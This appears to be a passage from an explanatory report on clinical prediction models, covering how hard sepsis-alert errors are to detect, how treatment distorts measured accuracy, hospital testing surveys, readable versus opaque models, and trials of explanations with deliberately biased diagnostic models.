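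Staff cannot tell from the alerts alone how many ill patients a model misses. In the example ward of 1,000 patients, 70 of them ill, the model flagged 242 patients, of whom 56 were ill, so it missed 14. Another model might flag only 60 patients on the same ward, 14 of them ill, and miss 56. Staff who followed up every alert would find that 23% were right with either model.

Checking the unflagged patients would show which cases the model had missed, but it would take extra work. In the 2021 Michigan study, staff would have had to follow about 18 unflagged patients to find one missed case.

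A badly calibrated probability looks normal too. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% either develops the illness or does not, and both outcomes are compatible with a true risk of 10% or 40%. The error shows up only in the outcomes of a group of patients with similar scores, and the group must be very large for rare events such as severe kidney injury.

### What 20 alerts can show

False alarms are easier to notice than missed patients, because staff see every one. But suppose a nurse does not know which of two sepsis tools the hospital has installed. One has a PPV of 12%, which is what Michigan measured for Epic's version 1. The other has a PPV of 25%, as Emory measured for version 2. The nurse follows up 20 alerts and learns for certain which patients had sepsis. If *p* is the PPV and the alerts are independent, the chance that exactly *k* of the 20 are right is

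C(20, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*)

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* alerts from 20. Adding up the chances gives:

| Alerts that were right, out of 20 | If the PPV is 12% | If the PPV is 25% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 or fewer | 79% | 23% |
| 4 or 5 | 19% | 39% |
| 6 or more | 3% | 38% |

The worse tool usually produces a count of three or fewer, but the better one does so almost a quarter of the time. A nurse who counted exactly three would have learned very little about which tool was in use, because that result has a 22% chance with the worse tool and a 13% chance with the better one.

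Suppose a vendor claims that a model's PPV is 25%, but it is really 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting a true claim, a nurse would have to follow up roughly 57 alerts. In San Diego, the nurses in two emergency departments saw about 235 COMPOSER alerts a month. If 100 nurses shared them equally, each would need about two years to see 57, while the hospital's records would contain that many in about a week.

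Staff can notice a change in the number of alerts much sooner. In the first wave of COVID-19, nurses at Michigan complained of a large rise in sepsis alerts, and the hospital paused them. *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* (Piatek) reports that daily alerts rose by 43% across 24 hospitals while patient numbers fell by 35%. That is 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. The nurses were right that something had changed, but they could not tell from the count what it was. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said the remaining patients may have been sicker, which should produce more alerts, or the change in patients may have made the model less accurate.

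### Outcomes that reach other people

The example optimistically assumes that the nurse learned what happened to all 20 patients. Emergency staff hand patients over within hours. *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians* describes a system built to tell them what happened afterwards, because clinicians are often unaware of how their actions affect patients' later health. The problem also occurs outside emergency departments. Bowen, Chiovaro and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring current physicians' failure to communicate clinical feedback back to transferring physicians*, studied doctors who take over a patient and do not report back to the colleague who transferred the patient.

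Data from the four health systems that tested Epic's version 2 suggest how often one clinician sees an alert and another sees the outcome. Wong and colleagues reported that only 39% of sepsis cases at Michigan began in the emergency department. In Oregon, a quarter of the septic patients met the definition more than 75 hours after they arrived, several shifts later. A nurse who saw a warning on the first evening and found the patient well at the end of the shift could reasonably have considered it a false alarm.

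Other outcomes take far longer. The care-management score predicted spending over the next year, and by the end of that year even a doctor who had seen the score would have forgotten it. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* points out that this delay also slows hospitals that monitor their models properly, and suggests tracking an earlier outcome as a warning sign. For example, a hospital with a model that predicts 30-day survival could track how well it predicts 5-day survival. This would catch some problems sooner, but a model could get worse at predicting late deaths while staying good at predicting early ones.

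### Alerts that prevent what they predict

If an alert leads to treatment that prevents the illness, the illness never appears in the record and the alert looks false. Suppose that on the ward of 1,000 patients, the model flags 56 who would become ill without treatment, and treatment prompted by the alerts prevents the illness in half of them. Those 28 correct alerts would then look false.

| | What would have happened without alerts | What the record shows |
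| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged and ill | 56 | 28 |
| Flagged and not ill | 186 | 214 |
| Not flagged and ill | 14 | 14 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| PPV | 23% | 12% |

The model is as good as before, but its measured PPV has halved because it helped prevent 28 people from becoming ill. So even if a nurse could follow up enough alerts to be sure that a tool's PPV was 12%, she could not tell from that figure whether the tool was poor or was good and being used well.

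Effective treatment can make a useful model appear to perform worse than chance. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools in the Presence of Confounding* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026; first presented in 2025) simulated this by altering real data from a published model that predicts hospital patients' deterioration. With a set probability, the simulation marked each untreated patient the model had flagged as treated. If that patient had gone on to deteriorate, it deleted the deterioration with a second probability, as though the treatment had worked. As both probabilities approached 1, the measured AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model's scores had not changed. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means that high-scoring patients now generally did better than low-scoring ones. A hospital that relied on this figure alone might switch off a model that was saving lives.

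Each obvious remedy has a drawback. A hospital could hide the scores for randomly chosen patients and test the model on them, but once staff rely on the alerts, this may put those patients at risk. It could track whether patient outcomes improve overall, but an accurate model won't improve outcomes if doctors ignore it or have no effective treatment, and outcomes can improve for unrelated reasons. It could add treatment as a model input, but Ansari and colleagues warn that this can make matters worse, because sicker patients get more treatment and the model learns to associate treatment with higher risk. Antibiotic orders in Epic's version 1 had much the same effect.

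Their own solution is to add the prevented cases back:

true PPV = measured PPV + (cases that the alerts prevented / patients flagged)

In the example, that is 28/242 + 28/242, or 23%, which is correct. But nobody can count the 28, because they are people who stayed well. The hospital has to estimate the number from how many extra patients received treatment and how well the treatment works. That estimate depends on having recorded everything that influences both who gets treated and who falls ill, which no one can test. In a simulation of a million patients, the method tracked the true figures closely, while the uncorrected PPV was off by about 65% once alerts had raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points. The method works only for models that make one prediction per patient and influence staff only through alerts, so it can't be used for sepsis models that rescore patients every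 15 minutes.

Prevention probably doesn't explain much of the sepsis models' low PPVs. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis stayed in line with past rates after version 2 went live at their four sites, although version 1 had been running there before, so this isn't a comparison with no alerts. Sepsis alerts can also raise the measured PPV. The Sepsis-3 definition requires a culture and antibiotics, so a doctor who orders both in response to a false alarm supplies part of the evidence that would make the alarm count as correct.

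A prediction can also bring about the outcome it predicts. If an intensive care model gives a patient a very high risk of death and doctors limit treatment as a result, the patient may die and the prediction will appear correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes the kinds of models that can harm patients in this way while keeping their measured accuracy. It also finds that a drop in a model's ability to rank patients by risk (its AUROC) after launch may be a sign that the model is helping. Once doctors act on the scores, AUROC alone is therefore not reliable evidence of whether a model helps or harms patients.

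### Small groups, and checks that repeat the mistake

Differences between groups are harder to see than overall errors because each group has fewer cases. Michigan's four-month test of Epic's version 2 covered 32,642 encounters, including 1,129 with Asian patients, of which 32 involved sepsis. Suppose the model caught 19 of those 32, or 59%. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 42% to 75%, so the hospital could not rule out that the model was much worse, or much better, for Asian patients than for others. An individual nurse might treat one or two Asian patients with sepsis in those four months.

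The care-management score had a larger gap and covered far more patients, but a family doctor would still have struggled to notice the gap. Patients with equal scores differ in many ways, and a doctor who compared a Black patient with a healthier White patient with the same score would have had no reason to think race explained the difference.

Comparing the scores with the wrong record would not have revealed the failures, even with more patients. Checking the care-management score against spending, or Epic's version 1 against bills for sepsis, would have reused the label the developer chose. Similarly, when the X-ray models were tested on new images from the training hospitals, their shortcuts still worked. In each case, copying the developer's test more closely would have given a hospital more reassurance.

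### How many hospitals test their models

Most of these obstacles are smaller for a hospital than for a nurse. A hospital can look up patients the model missed, follow people from one department to the next and pool thousands of cases, though it may not do so.

In *Health Affairs* in 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues examined whether hospitals test their predictive models, using 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, about 65% of hospitals used such models, nearly always to predict how inpatients would fare. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. Healthcare Dive reports that testing was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models. Nong told the University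 of Minnesota that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients, yet these hospitals were less likely to test them.

Hospitals were also less likely to test models used for outpatient follow-up or billing than those used to predict inpatients' risks, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Nong and colleagues suspect that hospitals wrongly see administrative uses as less risky. The care-management score, which was used to choose outpatients for extra help, is one of the less-tested kinds of model.

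*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) added the next year's survey. The first row of the table covers all hospitals that answered, and the other rows cover those that used predictive models.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used predictive models | 66% | 71% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
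| Tested some or a few for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested some or a few for bias | 29% | 17% |
| Monitored all or most models after launch | Not asked | 58% |

The 2024 headline figures, 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias, include hospitals that tested only a few of their models. The 61% and 44% from the *Health Affairs* study are close to the 2023 shares for "all or most" models, so comparing them with the headline figures would overstate the year's improvement. The 2024 shares for "all or most", 71% and 57%, are a fairer comparison and still show a real improvement, especially for bias.

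These figures probably overstate how much testing hospitals do. Only 51% of hospitals responded to the survey in 2024, and they reported on themselves. The survey went to whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer. Even so, 15% of respondents did not know whether anyone had tested the models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had tested them for bias. If that person doesn't know, a nurse on the ward is unlikely to. The percentages also don't distinguish between kinds of test, so a hospital that had compared a care-management score with cost could truthfully report testing for accuracy.

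Money is part of the reason for the gaps. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, argues that insurers rarely pay for continuous monitoring, so poorer health systems can't afford it and richer ones have little incentive to do it. Hospitals can't rely on national reporting either. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, some of which contain AI. Price cites a study by Boris Babic and co-workers, which found that 98% of the reports about AI devices between 2010 and 2023 concerned just five devices. Even complete reporting would be a poor way to find the failures described here, because someone has to recognise that a device harmed a particular patient before reporting it, and nobody could have identified which patients the care-management score had harmed.

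Models need repeated testing because patients, treatments and record-keeping change. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every model has an expiry date, usually unstated. Okunola, in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, notes that monitoring a model's inputs for changes can miss a loss of accuracy that matters to patients, while monitoring outcomes requires data that hospitals may not have.

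### Was opacity to blame?

The way researchers found these faults only partly supports a common argument against opaque models. People often cite the failures to argue that if nobody outside the company can see how a model works, nobody can see that it is broken.

| Model | Comparison that exposed the fault | What access to the formula or inputs added, or would have added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | Scores from before treatment, against a clinical definition of sepsis | A clue that antibiotic orders raised the score, but not that the labels came from bills |
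| Care-management score | Illness in Black and White patients with equal scores | Evidence that the label caused the gap, from retraining on other labels |
| Kidney-injury model | Accuracy and calibration by sex, in two health systems | A test of DeepMind's own model instead of an approximation |
| Chest X-ray models | Accuracy at other hospitals, and in samples with equal pneumonia rates | Little from reading them, but the chance to run them on altered images |

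All four discoveries came from people who had outcomes for thousands of patients and compared groups, hospitals or points in time, not from clinicians reading explanations of scores. Explanations came closest to revealing a fault in the COVID-19 models, where heat maps added detail to a suspicion that the researchers already had. The Michigan team that first showed how poorly Epic's version 1 performed needed only the scores and the patients' records. Version 1 was a weighted sum, so its complexity can't have hidden the fault.

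Singh, who led that work, nevertheless told the University of Michigan that medicine needs more open-source models, which outsiders can easily validate and hospitals can turn off if they prove useless. In an editorial on the Michigan study, Anand Habib, Anthony Lin and Richard Grant wrote that more complex tools "may present insurmountable barriers to local external validation", according to a reader's comment on the blog post *Don’t trust people selling their methods (2023)*.

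Calling the barrier "insurmountable" seems too strong. Epic's version 2 is far more complex than version 1 and equally proprietary, yet four health systems validated it on their own patients. The barrier is much more serious for outsiders who can't run the model at all, such as the researchers who had to imitate DeepMind's kidney-injury model. They needed a working copy, though a readable one would also have helped.

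Secrecy also limits some newer kinds of monitoring. One way to estimate the uncertainty in a model's prediction for a patient is to train several copies of the model from different random starting points and compare their predictions. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* explains that nearly all methods of estimating uncertainty need the training data, the model's internal numbers or its intermediate results, which vendors usually keep secret. This is a good reason to want access, but these methods measure a model's confidence, and a model can be confidently wrong. If a model had learned to predict cost, or to recognise a scanner, every copy could give the same answer.

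Inputs and training details become much more valuable once somebody has found a fault. Outsiders with only the care-management scores and patients' diagnoses could have shown that Black patients were sicker at the same score, but they would have needed the data to retrain the model to show that the cost label was responsible or that a different label would shrink the gap. The most useful fact about both that score and Epic's version 1 was the label, which each owner could have stated in one sentence without revealing the formula.

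On this evidence, the faults went unnoticed more because of a lack of testing than because of opacity, and secrecy did harm mainly by making tests harder to run and their results harder to explain. But researchers found these four cases by comparing outcomes, so the sample is biased, and we can't tell from it how many faults only a reader of the formula would have caught. A mistake that affects one unusual kind of patient might never shift an average enough for a test to detect it, yet be obvious to a doctor reading the list of weights.

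## The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective, and the case for readable models

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh found that a computer program had learned from hospital records that pneumonia was less likely to kill people who also had asthma. Acting on that pattern could have been fatal. The researchers spotted it because the program produced rules that anyone could read, and the case has become a standard argument for using only readable models.

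### Choosing who could stay at home

The project aimed to save money by identifying pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, built eight models from the records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals. About 11% of these patients died in hospital. The models included a logistic regression, sets of if-then rules and a small neural network. They could use 46 facts about each patient, including whether the patient had asthma.

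The records covered only hospital patients, so the models could learn who survived with hospital care, but not who would have survived without it. Cooper and colleagues therefore had to assume, as they stated, that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. The ideal test would have been to send some patients home at random, which would have been unethical.

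The doctors on the project wanted a cautious model. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) let the user set how much worse it was to rate a patient who died as low-risk than to rate a survivor as high-risk. The researchers tried different settings on 4,352 test patients, 451 of whom died.

| Cost of a missed death, relative to a false alarm | Patients called low-risk | Deaths among them | Overall accuracy |
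| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4,305 | 422 (9.8%) | 90% |
| 10 | 2,926 | 88 (3.0%) | 74% |
| 30 | 1,521 | 15 (1.0%) | 45% |

The doctors accepted a death rate of about 1% among low-risk patients, which meant choosing a model that was wrong about more than half of all patients. Even this strict standard could not protect people with asthma, because those in the records had survived more often, and calling them low-risk would usually have counted as a correct prediction.

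### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule-learning program produced a rule linking a history of asthma to a lower risk of death. According to the paper, hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. A model that used this pattern to decide admissions could have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had lowered their risk.

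The neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one of the project's datasets, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. It had surely learned the asthma pattern too, since the rules contained it. The team knew several ways to correct the network for asthma, such as retraining it without that input, but they rejected it because they were more worried about similar patterns that they did not know to look for. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually intensive care, and the network might have learned to send them home. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

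Rich Caruana worked on the original project, but this account dates from two decades later, and the project's papers from the 1990s do not mention the asthma rule. The pattern is well established, because Caruana's team found it again in the same 14,199 records, but the explanation is less certain, since the 2015 paper gives no figures for how many patients with asthma went to intensive care. Doctors may also have admitted people with asthma when their pneumonia was relatively mild, which would make them look safer than other inpatients even with the same treatment. Under either explanation, it would be dangerous to send someone home because of this pattern.

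### A model made of curves

Caruana and colleagues wanted a model as accurate as the opaque ones that doctors could still check and correct. They used a generalised additive model with pairwise terms, which calculates the probability of death, *p*, from

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

The left-hand side is the log-odds, which expresses a probability on a scale where contributions can be added up. β₀ is the starting value for an average patient. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve that converts one input, such as age, into points, and each *f*ᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs. Positive points raise the predicted risk and negative points lower it.

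In an ordinary logistic regression, every *f*ⱼ is a straight line, so each extra year of age adds the same amount. Here the training method can fit a curve of any shape to the data. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 until 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A pairwise term represents the effect of two inputs in combination and can be displayed as a coloured grid. In the grid for age and cancer, cancer added most to the risk of the youngest adults.

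The software fits the single-input curves first. It then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs of inputs by how much of the remaining error they explain, and keeps the most useful. The pneumonia model used 10 pairs and 46 single inputs, a total of 56 terms, which a doctor could look through in one sitting.

### Finding and changing the asthma term

All the single-input graphs have the same vertical scale, so a clinician can compare them to see which inputs matter most and whether they raise or lower the predicted risk. The asthma graph has only two values, for patients with and without the condition, and the value for patients with asthma is below zero. A doctor who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous would question this.

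The doctor can then delete the term, which sets its contribution to zero, or redraw it so that asthma adds to the risk. The table shows the effect of each choice for a hypothetical 45-year-old with asthma. The baseline and the points for age come from the paper, and the other numbers are made up.

| | As trained | Asthma term deleted | Asthma term redrawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
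| Age | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| All other terms | −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Asthma | −0.50 | 0 | +0.50 |
| Total | −4.17 | −3.67 | −3.17 |
| Predicted risk of death | 1.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |

If the hospital treated everyone with a predicted risk below 2% at home, this patient would go home under the original model and be admitted under either edited version.

The problem is easier to see than to correct. The records can't show how often people with asthma would die without hospital care, so whoever redraws the graph has to find that number elsewhere or guess. Testing the edited model on the same records wouldn't show whether the correction was right. Even a correct edit would probably make the model look slightly less accurate, because the patients with asthma in those records did survive more often.

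The graphs also revealed problems that nobody had noticed in the 1990s and that AUROC alone would not have shown. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more intensive care. The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. When the team checked, they found no heart rates recorded in that range, because the database stored both normal and missing values as zero.

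### Accuracy against the opaque models

Caruana and colleagues compared their models with two opaque methods that combine many decision trees, random forests and LogitBoost. They used the pneumonia data and a much larger set of records from a hospital that wanted to predict which patients would return within 30 days of going home. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
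| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs was the most accurate on pneumonia and practically tied for first on readmission. The table leaves out the neural network that the project had rejected. The paper reports that the network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia data, which would put it at roughly 0.86, level with the additive model. So using a readable model seems to have meant little or no loss of accuracy here.

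The models also differed little in the project's earlier results, where Cooper and colleagues used each one to select the patients most likely to survive. Death rates among the selected patients differed by less than one percentage point between models. The researchers estimated that they would need between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients to distinguish logistic regression from the other models, depending on the comparison.

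But some of the same researchers later argued that small differences matter. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used records of 2,287 patients, this time including people treated at home. A neural network was the best of 11 models at predicting death and severe complications. The researchers concluded that even a slightly better model could noticeably improve care because pneumonia is so common and expensive, though they said the assumptions behind their estimate needed further testing. A hospital that accepts a less accurate model because it is readable should therefore count the patients it may misclassify as a result.

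The readmission model is also harder to call readable, because its 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms are too many for anyone to check one by one. The researchers instead listed the terms that added most to an individual patient's score. One patient had a predicted 93% chance of readmission, mainly because of 40 earlier inpatient visits, many of them recent. Such a list resembles feature attribution, but its points come directly from the model's calculation rather than from an estimate made afterwards. The list shows only a small part of that calculation, so a harmful term that never ranks near the top for any patient could go unnoticed.

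### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, used examples like this to make a general case against opaque models in high-stakes decisions. She starts by arguing that post hoc explanations cannot be completely faithful to the model. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be a readable copy of it, and nobody would need the original. So any simpler explanation must be wrong for some patients, and users can't tell which ones.

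An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while misdescribing how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret formula that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlations with age and criminal history.

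She also argues that opaque models are often no more accurate than readable ones. She limits this claim to structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table of ages, diagnoses and test results. On records from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 items. In her own work on failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. Understanding the models helped her team find and fix errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did.

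Short models do not have to be crude rules of thumb. A computer can search for the set of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the computer adds a rule only if that rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best set of rules is computationally hard, but Rudin reports that the CORELS algorithm did it for the Florida data in under a minute.

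Readable models have practical advantages too. A judge who could see that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime would know to take it into account separately. Short models also leave less room for typing errors. If staff enter 130 items per form and get 1% of all entries wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin concludes that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid an opaque model wherever an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker rule would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how well readable ones perform on the same task. She admits that readable models take more time and expertise to build and that companies would find them harder to sell. Caruana (2017) goes further, arguing in a talk on transparent machine learning that even a model with an AUROC of 0.95 is unsafe to use on patients until a human expert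 can understand and edit it.

Medicine already uses hundreds of short scoring systems, including one for pneumonia. *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) presents a rule that sorts patients into five risk classes using only 20 facts about each patient. The researchers worked from data on 14,199 inpatients, apparently the same ones the Pittsburgh project used.

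The argument about accuracy is the stronger half of Rudin's case, because anyone can check it by training both kinds of model on the same data. Her argument about faithfulness proves less than she suggests, because an explanation can expose a serious fault without reproducing the whole model. Rudin herself says that the shortcuts in the pneumonia X-ray models would have been noticed with an interpretable model "or even an explainable model". If she is right, an imperfect explanation can sometimes be enough to reveal a serious fault.

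### Images, free text and a priest's visit

Rudin's claim about accuracy is not easily applied to images. A doctor can interpret a curve for blood pressure, but not one for the brightness of a single pixel. Rudin accepts that neural networks have a large advantage with images and that readability is much harder to define there. She suggests building models that base their predictions on comparisons with past cases, but a radiologist would still have to judge whether the comparisons used the right features.

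Detailed hospital records raise a similar difficulty. In *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series*, Deasy, Liò and Ercole (2019) trained a neural network on all 13,233 variables that staff at a Boston hospital had entered in patients' charts, without first choosing which ones made medical sense. After 48 hours of data, the network predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.70 and 0.66 for two standard severity scores.

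A visit from a priest, instructions about resuscitation and a record that the next of kin would give consent were among the network's strongest predictors of impending death. All three often mean that staff or relatives already expect the patient to die. The network's predictions therefore partly reflected their judgement, much as the predictions of Epic's first sepsis model reflected clinicians' judgement when it used antibiotic orders. This may explain some of the network's lead over the standard scores. Abgrall and colleagues add that the predictions could go wrong if the pattern of religious visits changed.

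The team could see these entries because the network weights each type of entry, which produces a ranked list. Deasy and colleagues call the model interpretable and suggest that a clinician could skip such entries and consider the next ones on the list, but a skipped entry still affects the score. In an additive model, someone could delete the priest's visit and see exactly how the prediction changed, but this model passes the weighted entries through a network that nobody can follow. The ranking was also sometimes baffling. For one dying patient, it prioritized a note that he had no known drug allergies, and the researchers could not say why.

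### Curves that mislead

Readable terms can mislead when inputs overlap. The pneumonia data recorded wheezing and chronic lung disease as well as asthma. If a hospital removed asthma from the inputs and retrained the model, the model might assign a lower risk to wheezing, because many people with asthma wheeze. Some patients with asthma would then still get risk scores that were too low. Deleting the asthma term without retraining avoids this shift, but the graphs for other inputs may already reflect part of the link between asthma and lower risk. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing inputs can change the remaining graphs, and that none of the graphs shows cause and effect.

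People also easily invent reasons for whatever shape they see. The age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86, then falls after 100. The researchers wondered whether retirement explained the first jump and whether the second arose because doctors treated patients over 85 differently. They thought the fall after 100 was probably an error due to having so few patients that old, but they also suggested that people who live that long may be unusually hardy. They said they could not tell which details were real. A busy clinician might accept the first plausible explanation and miss a harmful error in the curve.

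Evidence from models in everyday use also favours simple formulas less than the pneumonia results do. Epic's tree-based sepsis model beat the company's older weighted-sum model in the 2026 comparison, although better labels and inputs may explain part of the difference. Hospitals therefore can't assume that an existing simple model is as good as its opaque replacement.

### Do people catch errors in a model they can read?

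The asthma story suggests that people notice mistakes once they can see how a model works. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021) by asking online volunteers to estimate the prices of New York apartments. Each volunteer saw a prediction from a simple linear model. Some could also see the model's weights, while others saw only its inputs and prediction.

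Volunteers who saw the weights of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But they did not follow its advice more closely, and seeing the weights made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment's odd features. Abgrall and colleagues also mention information overload as a possible reason explainable models can make users overconfident.

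The volunteers had no expertise comparable to a doctor's knowledge of patients, so clinicians might do better. Their task also differed from the one in Pittsburgh, where researchers examined the rules before anyone used them on a patient and had time to ask why asthma would lower the risk of death. The volunteers had to judge an apartment and a model at the same time, which is closer to what a doctor does when shown a score and its reasons during a shift.

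## Explanations tested against wrong image diagnoses

Several teams have used medical images to test whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's mistakes. The explanations were heat maps, similar cases or written reasons. The researchers knew which advice was wrong, often because they had introduced the errors deliberately, so they could measure over-reliance directly.

### Heat maps that highlighted bone

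In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) surveyed 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The online survey described nine patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous loss of lung function. Clinicians saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting obstruction of the airways) had caused the respiratory failure.

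According to The Hospitalist, the first two cases came without a model's advice, the next six came with it, and the last came with the opinion of an imaginary colleague. Three of the six predictions were from a standard model and three were from a model with a deliberate bias. MedPath's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists the three biases:

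- The first model always rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over.
- The second always rated heart failure as likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more.
- The third always rated COPD as likely if the X-ray had been through a particular image filter.

Each clinician saw predictions with only one of these biases, and standard predictions for the other two diagnoses. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with every prediction and 231 to see the predictions alone. Clinicians working unaided were right in 73.0% of their judgements. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

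| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than the standard model raised it. Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed illnesses the patients did not have. On a ward, such mistakes could lead to unnecessary antibiotics or heart failure drugs. The trial measured accuracy across all three diagnoses, but each biased model was wrong about only one, so the loss for that diagnosis was probably larger than the average.

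University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a heat map from the model that was biased by age. The map highlights the patient's bones, because low bone density is a sign of age, and leaves the lungs mostly unmarked. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team considered these faults obvious and expected participants to notice them and stop relying on the model.

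With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heat maps may have had no effect, or they may have prevented more than half of the accuracy loss from biased advice. Even at the favourable end, clinicians would still have been less accurate with biased advice than with no advice. The apparent 1.5-point benefit of heat maps with the standard model is also uncertain. But there is no sign in these results that heat maps made over-reliance worse, as explanations did in the invented example of 100 patients.

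Every clinician saw the two unaided cases first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparisons with the baseline. These effects are less likely to have affected the comparison between clinicians with and without heat maps, because assignment to those groups was random.

Experts showed a similar pattern when given advice of ordinary quality. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. Only the first increase was statistically significant.

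### Written reasons and lay people

A written rationale seems easier to use than a heat map, because it names the features that supposedly support the diagnosis. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared four ways of presenting a model's diagnosis of a skin condition:

- the prediction and the model's confidence alone
- a heat map
- similar images with the same diagnosis
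- a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 photographs as showing either a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The model's advice was always right for 10 of the 12 and wrong for the other two. The advice raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, mostly because people mistook fewer harmless moles for cancer. The table shows the change in percentage points.

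| Form of advice | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | All images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

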